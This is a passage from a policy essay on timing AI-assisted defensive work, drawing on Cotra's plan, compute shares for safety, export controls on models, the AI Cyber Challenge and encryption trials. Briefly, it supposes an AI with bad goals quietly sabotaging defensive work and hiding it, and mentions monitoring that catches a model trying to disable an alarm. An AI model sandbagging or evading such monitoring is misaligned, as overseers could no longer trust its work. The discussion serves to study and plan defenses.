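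The objection holds for facts that AI can work out from what already exists, such as what a program does, which devices contain a faulty library and what a published standard requires. It also holds for some of the digital twins, because the Vanderbilt team plans to have language models build them from user manuals and public code. It fails for choices nobody has made, permissions nobody has granted and private records nobody has kept or shared. For example, a later model can't look up why an engineer rejected a repair in 2026 if the engineer didn't write down the reason.

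People may also want to write some tests without AI's help. If the same model writes the specification and the program, one misunderstanding can affect both. Cotra adds that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to do poor work on any defense that could later be used against it. It would have more trouble hiding this from tests that people had prepared and kept private.

Today's AI can help with all of this by interviewing staff, sorting old service records and drafting rules for people to correct. If the hospital team has only one free week this year, it should probably use that week to have doctors and nurses decide what the pump should do when the sensor fails, and leave the formal logic to a later model.

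## Will enough AI labor be available for defense?

The hospital team's tests and safety rules will help only if the team can get a strong enough model, and the computing power to run it, when it needs them. Many others, including the company that owns the model, may want to use it at the same time.

### Cotra's plan

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra said that once AI has taken over all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company, progress that people had expected to take ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. Her plan at that point is to move as much AI labor as possible from improving AI to protecting people from the AI that comes next.

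She has four main jobs in mind:

- Alignment, which means making AI systems honest and willing to do what people intend, including the later systems they help to build.
- Cyberdefense, such as finding and fixing flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use them.
- Biodefense, which includes detecting new pathogens, developing treatments and manufacturing protective equipment, perhaps with robots.
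- Better collective decisions, such as finding policies that most people could accept or terms that rival countries could agree on.

Each generation of AI would help people manage the risks from the next. Cotra compares this to cars, which made drive-by shootings possible but also let the police chase the gunmen. She admits that society had far longer to adjust to cars.

The plan is compatible with slowing AI down. By default, almost all AI labor might go into improving AI, and in a complete pause none would, but people could choose any share in between. Cotra would like to stretch the critical period from one year to ten or twenty, and people would spend much of the extra time on defensive work.

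### What the plan needs

The first condition is a long enough critical period. Cotra thinks it must last at least six months to a year without any special slowdown, and people must notice it coming. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, nobody would have time to redirect AI labor to defense.

To help with defense, AI must also be good at more than AI research. Cotra imagines systems that are very good at helping the next model learn from fewer examples but useless for everything else. The critical period could then pass without AI doing any defensive work. She expects AI to be weaker at jobs further from programming and machine learning, such as negotiation and moral philosophy. Much alignment research is close to both fields.

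One remedy is to have the AI researchers train models for the neglected subjects, but that takes time too. If the critical period lasts 12 months and a good biodefense model takes four months to train, only eight months remain to use it. A model that can design dangerous viruses might also arrive before one that knows enough medicine and biology to stop them.

### 100 workers out of 100,000

Even if AI can do defensive work, its owners may not use it for that. Cotra considers this the most likely way for the plan to fail. She imagines a company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people that puts only 100 of them on safety. That could be more safety researchers than the company had before, but still far too few for how fast its AI is improving.

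The temptation may grow as AI gets better at research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI makes a company's research labor four times as productive, each extra chip adds 2.1 times as much progress as before, because researchers have more ideas to test. The company then has a reason to keep adding chips to its own research until that research uses four times as many as before. Cotra's plan depends on this improvement in AI labor, but the improvement also means the company gives up more research progress for each chip it uses for defense instead.

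At least one published figure can now be compared with Cotra's 100. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of July 13–20, 2026. The same share of 100,000 workers would be 6,000, far more than the 100 Cotra feared. But this is one company's estimate for one week, and it doesn't show how Anthropic divided its AI labor, because AI-driven research used only about 12% of that computing. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work by its own measure. The safety share could change a great deal as Claude takes over the rest.

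OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This larger figure measures the computing used to watch AI systems and doesn't show how much goes to safety research.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that amount, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI also never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

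According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all also weakened or dropped more recent pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

In November 2026, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) was still calling for companies to make a firm commitment to spend 25% of their compute on safety once their models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that goes to safety, so it is more an analogy than an estimate of what AI needs. The commitment would also start late, since one forecast puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210.

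### When the best model isn't for sale

Defenders outside the AI companies have to buy AI labor from them. Cotra expects this to be possible at the start of the critical period, when she thinks the leading companies will be within about a month of each other and will need the revenue. Later, the same one-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability. It puts the leader 5% ahead if models improve by 5% a month, but 50% ahead if AI research speeds up until they improve by 50% a month. The leader could then sell a product slightly better than its rivals' and keep its best model for itself.

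Companies already test models before outsiders can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they confirmed in December. A private model can still do defensive work, but its owner decides which work it does.

Governments can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

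Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Defenders use AI for this every day, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

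On June 26 the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The broadcaster DW reported that the department withdrew the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic said Fable 5 would be back worldwide the next day. Axios wrote that the loss of access had hurt the cyber capabilities of US allies.

In the same period, OpenAI first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies at the government's request, and the government approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. When the limits ended in July, a White House official said OpenAI had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defenders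 therefore had no published rule to help them plan for such limits.

Nineteen days without a model is a short delay for a year-long project. But a defender who follows the cheapest plan, and buys nearly all its AI labor in the last few weeks before the deadline, could lose most of those weeks. An account with a second company would have helped only partly, because in the last days of June most customers could get neither company's newest models and would have had to use older ones.

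That would have been good enough for many jobs. Three days after the order, BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported that security experts had been trying to tell operators of industrial equipment that they didn't need Mythos and shouldn't wait for it.

### How AI labor can get cheaper and scarcer

AI labor can become scarce even while the price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling. The price of a job is the computing it takes multiplied by the price of computing. Suppose that over one year better software cuts the computing needed for a fixed level of ability 13-fold, while a shortage makes chips five times as expensive to rent. A job that last year's best model could do becomes 2.6 times cheaper. A job that needs this year's best model costs five times as much as a job that needed the best model last year, assuming the two models use the same amount of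 computing.

Library proofs should therefore stay cheap even during a shortage, but a team racing against attackers who have the newest models will pay more. If the company that makes the newest model won't sell it, that team can't buy the labor at all.

There are some signs of a shortage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that when the White House reportedly held up wider access to Mythos, officials gave limited computing as one important reason. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Defenders can still rent chips from other owners, though that may get harder within a few years because the leading developers are adding chips faster than the rest of the world.

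Defenders also have to compete with ordinary customers for AI labor. Cotra points out that society spends little on biodefense today because people would rather pay for other things, and AI doesn't change that. If a media company can turn each dollar of AI labor into three dollars of sales, it can outbid a team designing a cheap virus detector, since most people the detector protects will never pay for it.

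Outside researchers already work on a much smaller scale than the companies. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips to have its models look for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which is free for outside safety researchers, has 80 A100s and would have to run nonstop for a year to match that one test. Nvidia has pledged much more, computing worth $250 million for British safety researchers, but it is spread over five years (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026).

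### Chips, shares and contracts

Cotra suggests that a funder protect itself against rising computing prices by owning assets that gain value when those prices rise. The funder could buy chips, rent them out in normal times and use them for defense during the critical period. A simpler choice is to hold shares in Nvidia or other companies that profit from demand for AI.

Suppose a fund puts a share *h* of its money into an asset that exactly follows the price of computing, and keeps the rest in cash. If that price is later *k* times as high, the fund can buy

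h + (1 − h)/k

times as much computing as it could today. The table applies this to a fund of $100 million and gives the results at today's prices.

| Share of fund that follows computing prices | Price halves | Price stays the same | Price rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Half | $150 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| All | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

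Like insurance, the protection is worth a lot if the price of computing rises fivefold, but the fund misses out on some cheap computing if the price halves.

Real assets don't follow the price this closely. If a war over Taiwan stopped chip production, existing chips would become very expensive to rent, but shares in Nvidia might fall because it would have few new chips to sell. Owning chips avoids this problem, but chips lose value as better ones come out, and somebody has to house and operate them. The owner also needs a model to run on them, and Cotra notes that getting the latest one would probably require a deal with its developer.

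A defender could try to secure AI labor in advance through a contract with an AI company that guarantees a certain amount of use at an agreed price. The contract would have to cover the best model the company uses internally, or the company could satisfy it with an outdated one. The company might still choose to pay the penalty if its own research were valuable enough. A contract also wouldn't protect against an order like the one in June, when Anthropic had to cut off its customers despite any promises it had made them. Only the government could have made an exception, and it took two weeks to approve the first list. The government could draw up a list of essential defenders before the next emergency.

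### Funders who wait too long

A funder with plenty of money may still not spend it in time. Rob Wiblin told Cotra that if he ran a large foundation and saw the first signs of the critical period, he might dither for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion and having nothing to show for it. Cotra found this very plausible and added that AI might be excellent at mathematics and safety research while still making terrible mistakes in a foundation's own work. In that case, the staff could not tell from direct experience that it was time to spend.

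She advises testing regularly how much of the grantees' work AI can do, and tracking grants that pay for AI labor separately so that the foundation can see whether those grants are growing as fast as AI is improving. A foundation could also set the conditions for a large grant now, for instance by agreeing to release $50 million as soon as a model passes a particular set of biodefense tests. Its board could then debate the tests this year instead of during the critical period.

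AI companies can hesitate in the same way. Cotra thinks big companies are bad at sudden changes and would prefer that they gradually raise the share of their AI labor devoted to safety. A company going from 6% to 50% over 18 months would need to add about 2.4 percentage points a month, which is easier to plan than a single jump at the end.

### Labor that people can't trust

AI labor also has to be safe to use. An AI with bad goals could sabotage work that people don't check, but if people check everything, they become the bottleneck, as the open-source maintainers did in 2026.

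OpenAI's 20% overhead for automatic monitoring suggests that it can be far cheaper than human review. But monitoring that catches a model trying to disable an alarm won't necessarily show whether the model's vaccine design works.

Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early AI systems they don't fully trust. If they can't, she hopes AI companies will have to say so publicly, which might persuade governments to slow AI development. People would then have more time to build the defenses but would need to do it without AI's help.

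### Public reports and legal quotas

If companies published how they divide their AI labor, outsiders could at least see whether the companies were carrying out the plan. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let several outside organizations work inside the company and verify the figures.

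Outside access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its November report, but it couldn't publish the evidence. Companies may find it easier to publish a percentage of computing than a research result, because the percentage reveals fewer secrets.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a fuller system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps improve AI, and have an independent auditor check the totals. Companies would then move computing away from improving AI. In their illustration, that work falls from 64% of computing to 19%, service to customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence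 explosion by a year.

Most of the computing this frees would go to customers, and the supply of AI labor for sale would be 2.7 times as large. That could help a biodefense team that buys AI labor, though it would still have to outbid the media company.

A law could require something similar, but it would have to define safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Cotra imagines auditors going from team to team asking what everyone is working on, but doubts that regulators now have the technical knowledge to judge the answers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as work that improves AI, because a company under pressure will describe as much of its work as it can as safety. Adopting such a strict rule could shrink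 a company's safety share without any change in what its researchers do, so figures from two companies are comparable only if both use the same definition.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, it matters little for a rule that cuts the work of improving AI from 64% to 19%, but it would be a serious problem for a rule that only raises safety research from 4% to 11%. A cap on improving AI would therefore be easier to enforce than a quota for safety research.

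Lawmakers can set a share before they know which safety methods will work. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share early has little downside unless the safety work also makes AI more capable, so the definition of safety research matters here too.

Companies could also try to agree on a share, so that none falls behind. Cotra expects such a contract to run into serious antitrust problems unless the government helps. Some people in the industry want that help. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary.

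### Open-weight models as a fallback

A defender who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it if an AI company raises its prices or withdraws its models. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for proving a software library correct but a great deal in a race against attackers. The defender still needs chips to run the model.

A government could restrict even this fallback. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can easily imagine a ban like the one on Mythos covering open models that American companies develop, or any open model running on American servers. The defender would still have the model files but might not be allowed to use them.

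The team repairing infusion pumps could keep an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers and test every few months which repairs it can do. The team can finish those repairs without anyone's permission, so it should start with the repairs the model can't do, while it still has access to a better one.

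## Do early defenses teach lessons or lock in old designs?

The infusion-pump team could start repairs this month with the open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. A stronger model may redo those repairs later, but the team would by then have learned how repairs go on a working ward. But the hospital could also arrange its contracts and routines around a weak tool and keep it after better ones exist.

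### What people learn only from use

A laboratory test measures a defense against problems its designers chose, but attackers look for others. Suppose a hospital cuts the time it takes to install a patch from a month to a day. Google Cloud reports that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists, so even installing it the next day would be too late to stop many attacks. The hospital could study its own break-ins to learn how often this happens and whether to spend more on isolating infected machines.

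Using early defenses also shows which warnings people ignore. If a tool raises 50 alarms a night and 49 are false, the staff will soon stop reading them. Even correct reports can be unwelcome. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticized Google for sending them valid bugs without patches. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

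Finally, the first real repair shows who has to approve a change. The team might discover that the hospital pharmacist must sign off on every update because the pumps store their drug limits in the same file.

Some of what the team learns will be useless with the next model. The pharmacist's approval will still be necessary, but a prompt that stops today's model from misreading one pump's records may not help. A single finding can also be only partly reusable. If nurses can deal with ten alarms a night, that limit applies to any later system, but the team will need to find a new setting to stay within it.

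### How an old design stays in use

Suppose a hospital buys a program that watches its network for intruders. The contract runs for five years, a regulator certifies the program with one particular AI model, 300 employees learn to use it, and six other programs read its alerts in the supplier's own format. Two years later, a better program would save the hospital $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over the rest of the contract. Switching would cost:

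- $150,000 to leave the contract
- $300,000 for a new certification
- $100,000 to retrain the staff
- $250,000 to rewrite the six programs

Switching would cost $800,000 in total, so the hospital keeps a program it would no longer choose. Stronger AI could weaken this lock-in by reducing the cost of rewriting. If rewriting cost only $20,000, the total would fall to $570,000, and switching would be barely worth the money. But AI would do little to reduce the costs of the contract or the certification.

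Economists call it *path dependence* when early choices shape later ones. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use even though the later Dvorak layout was faster.

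In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed with a mathematical model how chance can decide which design wins. For example, hospitals might choose one at a time, in random order, between two formats for sharing repair records. Half prefer format A by 3 points, and half prefer format B by 3 points. Each hospital also gains 1 point for every earlier hospital that chose the same format. At first, each hospital picks its favorite. Once A leads by four hospitals, even those that prefer B do better with A, so every later hospital chooses it. On average, one format gets this far ahead after 16 hospitals. If a third format worth 10 points more appears when 40 hospitals use A, no hospital gains by switching alone, although all would gain by switching together. An official standard can have the same effect sooner, because it gives one format the lead at once.

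Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Dvorak may have been involved in the US Navy test that favored it, and a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. They also argued that if a better design is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can make money by arranging the switch. An old design that stays in use may therefore be the cheapest choice by then, as it is for the hospital that would spend $800,000 to save $600,000. If the hospital made a mistake, it was signing a five-year contract when a shorter one would have cost little more.

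Their argument is weaker for defenses, because the people who would gain from a switch often aren't the ones who would pay for it. If an outdated program lets an intruder steal medical records, the patients suffer much of the harm, but they don't choose the hospital's software.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to August 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build *cyber reasoning systems*, which find and repair software flaws without human help. Much stronger models appeared within months of the final, so the contest is a good test of which parts of an early defense remain useful.

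In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the seven finalists' code and the contest's records. Several of these researchers had competed, including members of the winning team. In the final, the systems worked alone for about 143 hours on 24 open-source projects in which the organizers had hidden 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organizers scored each result by how much of a developer's time it would save or waste. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. A team could gain seven points for correctly grouping its findings about a flaw, or lose seven for grouping them incorrectly.

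Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. Each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found real bugs that nobody had planted. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27 of these, though the projects did not regard all of them as security problems.

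The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to how reliably the systems ran. One of the programs, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another team's system stopped for good when its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzz tests and a general coding agent on the same flaws under ideal conditions to see how much the teams' special techniques had mattered. The fuzz tests found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the agent, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly patched 33. A system that used only these two methods, but ran reliably, would have finished in the top three. The lesson about reliability applies to teams with any model, because a system with a better model still needs basics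 such as enough disk space.

### What people still used in 2026

The finalists had to release their systems as open source to accept their prizes, according to DARPA (2024). But in March 2026, Chin and colleagues found that all seven remained largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Each depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. When Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the work at a conference in August, they had changed "all seven" to "the majority". A slide in Chin's talk *OSS-CRS* (2026) listed two of the systems as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

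Making the winner's code usable took surprisingly little work. Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, moved three parts of Atlantis to a framework that runs on a single computer. The parts took about one, three and a little over four person-days, and their main bug-finding methods hardly changed. Someone who didn't know the code would probably have needed longer. Spending at most $50 on AI per project, the team used the new version to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the team had found 25 flaws in 16 projects by April. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, reports finding 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, of which maintainers have patched 36.

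Meanwhile, general-purpose tools caught up with part of what the contest systems did. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of ordinary coding agents and models on the contest's 63 flaws. The best combination fixed about 45, slightly more than the total for all seven contest systems. The agents had an easier job because they received an input that triggered each flaw, while the contest systems had to find the flaws first. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of agent.

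The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, changed its methods even more. Its contest system, Buttercup, split the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models, because the team believed that well-divided problems didn't need the best ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), an account of a project with OpenAI, doesn't mention Buttercup but describes a nearly opposite approach. The engineers told GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable bugs and gave it no instructions on how. In under a day, the model built a fuzz-testing lab that they estimate would have taken one of their experts two to three weeks. Buttercup's fixed steps were therefore partly an adaptation to weaker models, but fuzz testing itself was still useful.

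The contest's planted flaws have stayed in use longer than most of the systems built to find them. Team Atlanta has used them for testing, and *Prism* (2026), a newer repair system, fixed 77 of the 92 it was tested on.

One lesson from the contest that also held for stronger models is that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches by two simple agents using a 2025 model, 38% to 46% of those that had passed were wrong. In Team Atlanta's test with 2026 models, the figure was still 20% to 40%. Some patches stopped a crash by skipping work the program was supposed to do.

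The other lesson is that a system needs each project's definition of a security bug. According to Woeste, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception, or error signal, when it processes a file. The contest systems reported some of those exceptions as flaws. Trail of Bits found in 2026 that giving a model one project's security documentation greatly reduced the model's false alarms. A maintainer who wrote down such rules after the contest could have used them with any model since.

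The contest led to little lock-in, mainly because so few people depended on the systems afterward. The systems were closely tied to one cloud setup, which made them hard to adopt and would have made them hard to replace. DARPA offered $1.4 million for putting the technology into real software, compared with $29.5 million in main prizes. It might have cheaply kept more of the systems in use by paying each team to get its system running on an outsider's computer before the contest cloud closed.

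### An encryption trial with a method that failed

Google's trials of post-quantum encryption show how to learn from a new defense without relying on it. Braithwaite (2016) announced in *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a small fraction of the connections between the Chrome browser and Google's servers would use a new method called New Hope alongside a conventional one. In such a *hybrid*, the browser and the server use each method to agree on a secret, then combine the two secrets into the key that protects the connection. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read anything, so users would be as safe as before if New Hope turned out to be weak.

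Google planned to end the experiment within two years so that New Hope wouldn't become a standard by accident, and stopped it after less than five months. According to ImperialViolet's *CECPQ1 results* (2016), a Google engineer's blog post, the longer messages delayed a typical connection by a millisecond and the slowest 1% by 150 milliseconds. The engineers also wanted to know whether network equipment would reject the new messages, since such problems can take years to fix, but nobody reported any.

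In 2019, Google and Cloudflare compared two other new methods, HRSS and SIKE, each combined with conventional encryption. SIKE's keys were about 330 bytes long and HRSS's about 1,100, but SIKE needed far more computation. Cloudflare's *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment* describes a trial that ran for 53 days and collected more than ten million records. HRSS was faster for most connections.

SIKE was faster only for the slowest 5% of connections. This result was convincing because the trial had favored SIKE. ImperialViolet's *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (2019) explains that the trial left out less powerful processors, on which SIKE would have been even slower. People who use test versions of Chrome also tend to have worse networks, where SIKE's short messages help.

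In 2022, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE. Their attack took about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor to break the version Google and Cloudflare had tested. Anyone who had recorded the trial's SIKE connections still couldn't read them, because the conventional encryption was intact. But those connections had no remaining protection against a future quantum computer, so by Mosca's inequality, SIKE had not helped protect data that must stay secret for decades. The attack didn't affect connections that used HRSS.

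Cloudflare's engineers had written code to make SIKE run faster on particular processors, and the attack made that code useless for protecting traffic. Their findings on message size and computing time were still valid because they didn't depend on SIKE being secure. The practice of combining a new method with an old one also continued. According to The SSL Store's *Google’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Experiment Successful*, Chrome later released another hybrid for general use. If a government had required SIKE alone in 2019, anyone with recordings of the encrypted traffic could have begun reading it in 2022.

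### Keeping a defense replaceable

A team can avoid depending on one AI model by making the model easy to swap. In Chin and colleagues' framework, the code refers to a model by a general name, and a settings file maps that name to a particular company's model. This setup makes it harder to use a feature that only one model has. Chin and colleagues also warn that a different model may find different bugs, so the team has to repeat its tests after each swap.

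Open data formats let a new system use what an old one collected. After the semifinal, the contest's organizers adopted the project format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service, because preparing each project separately had taken so much engineering work. The systems now in the framework can therefore examine more than 1,000 projects without special preparation for each, but a project without fuzz tests needs at least one before it can take part. An open format can also become locked in, as in Arthur's model, though any supplier can use it.

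An expiry date makes people reconsider whether to keep a design, but each renewal takes staff time, and a gap can open if no replacement is ready. When Google ended the New Hope trial, the connections in it went back to conventional encryption alone, so spies could record the traffic and perhaps decrypt it later. Google could accept that risk in an experiment, but a hospital should let only its contract or certification expire and keep the defense running until a new one works. It could also run the new defense alongside the old one, as Google did, if it can maintain both.

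A government can try a defense in a few hospitals before requiring it in all of them. This delays protection for the rest, and a small trial may miss problems that appear only at full scale. The AI Cyber Challenge had three unscored practice rounds, yet three teams still had severe breakdowns in the scored final. Results from volunteers can also be misleading, because a hospital that offers to take part probably has a better computer department than most.

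A government requirement, like a hospital's own permission to use AI, lasts longer if it doesn't name a product. But a rule that only requires hospitals to repair serious flaws within ten days takes longer to inspect, because inspectors have to check repair records instead of which program a hospital has bought.

### When is a pilot worth its price?

Suppose a group of 30 hospitals plans to introduce automatic pump repair and could first try it in one of them for $300,000. The pilot pays for itself if

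chance that it changes the later design × saving from the change > cost of the pilot

The saving is how much less the change costs before the other hospitals adopt the system than afterwards. If several findings are possible, the group can add up the expected savings from each.

| What the pilot might show | Chance | Saving from an early change | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses ignore the alerts | 20% | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
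| Pharmacists must approve each repair | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Today's model misreads one pump's records | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The expected saving is $500,000, so the pilot is worth $200,000 more than it costs. The most likely finding adds nothing to that saving because the group plans to use a newer model in the other hospitals. A finding also adds value only if the group would act on it. If the group has already signed a contract that fixes the design, the chance that it will change the design is close to zero, however much it learns from the pilot.

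Delay can make the pilot no longer worth running. If the pilot postpones the system in the other hospitals by three months, and going without the system costs them $1.2 million a year in expected damage, the delay adds $300,000 to the pilot's cost. The group then loses $100,000 by running the pilot. It could avoid most of the delay by running the pilot while its lawyers negotiate the contract, as long as nobody signs until the results are in.

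A pilot is also worth less when the design is easy to change later. Suppose the supplier can rewrite the alerts in all 30 hospitals at once, so learning about the problem early saves $300,000 instead of $1.5 million. The expected saving from the pilot drops to $260,000, which is less than the pilot costs even if it causes no delay. The group should then skip the pilot and start with the hospitals most at risk, correcting the alerts as complaints come in.

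## How would the decision go for three projects?

A funder can put any defensive project through the same five steps:

1. Split the work into stages, and write down what each costs and how long it takes.
2. Mark the stages that AI labor will make cheaper.
3. Work backward from the deadline to the last safe day to start each stage.
4. Compare what another month of waiting would save with the expected loss it would add.
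5. Choose build, prepare or wait for each stage.

In the fourth step, postponing a stage adds expected loss only if it delays the finished defense. If a hospital needs nine months to approve a tool that takes one month to build, it can put off building for eight months without staying exposed longer.

The three projects below are invented. Their inputs are published figures where possible and assumptions otherwise. In all three, AI labor gets 13 times cheaper each year, as in Epoch AI's benchmarks, though Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs.

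### Installing fixes in 100 hospitals

In the first project, a team works with maintainers to fix 40 serious flaws that reviewers have already confirmed in open-source software, then helps 100 hospitals install the fixes. Trail of Bits runs a service for the first part of this work, in which its experts check what AI finds and repair the code with the maintainers. They worked on 19 software projects in the first week.

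A funder could pay for a much larger patching project, but its cost is very hard to predict. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* estimates a median cost of about $1.9 billion, with a 5% chance of less than $31 million and a 5% chance of more than $168 billion. The cost of patching 40 flaws is much easier to estimate. Red Hat's *Patch management needs a revolution part 4* uses an illustrative cost of $1,000 per flaw, so patching 40 flaws in each of 100 hospitals would cost $4 million.

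| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paying maintainers | $1 million, 2 months to sign them up | Assumption |
| Checking and fixing 40 flaws | $1 million (half for AI labor), 2 weeks per flaw | Assumed cost, Anthropic's average time |
| Installing the fixes | $4 million, 12 months | Red Hat's illustration, ARPA-H's estimate of patching time |
| Searching for more flaws | $0.5 million (all for AI labor), 1 month | Assumption |
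| Chance of harm | 30% a year of losing $50 million | Assumption |

The last row gives an expected loss of $15 million a year. That is about a thousandth of what cyber incidents cost health care in 2023, which the think tank IFP puts at over $15 billion.

The deadline for this project has already passed. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Brotli, a compression library, even though fixed versions of Node.js, which uses Brotli, were available. Hospitals that hadn't installed the update were still exposed.

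Waiting would lower the cost of only half of the $1 million of checking and fixing. The first month of waiting would save about $96,000 but add $1.25 million in expected loss, so the funder should build this stage now. Waiting a month would make sense only if the yearly chance of an attack were below 2.3%, rather than the assumed 30%. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents have been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. That is a reason not to assume a chance much above 30%, but it doesn't suggest one as low as 2.3%.

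Installation takes far longer than repair. If a better model halved the two weeks it takes to fix a flaw, the hospitals would be safe one week sooner, after a wait of about a year. The money for installation should therefore go out immediately.

The funder should also pay maintainers from the start, because volunteers may not be available. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6, 2026. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching for JavaScript software. The foundation still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total yet. The curl project stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, but promised to handle emergencies for anyone with a support contract. Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with security reports, cites this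 exception to argue that pay makes security work a responsibility rather than a favor.

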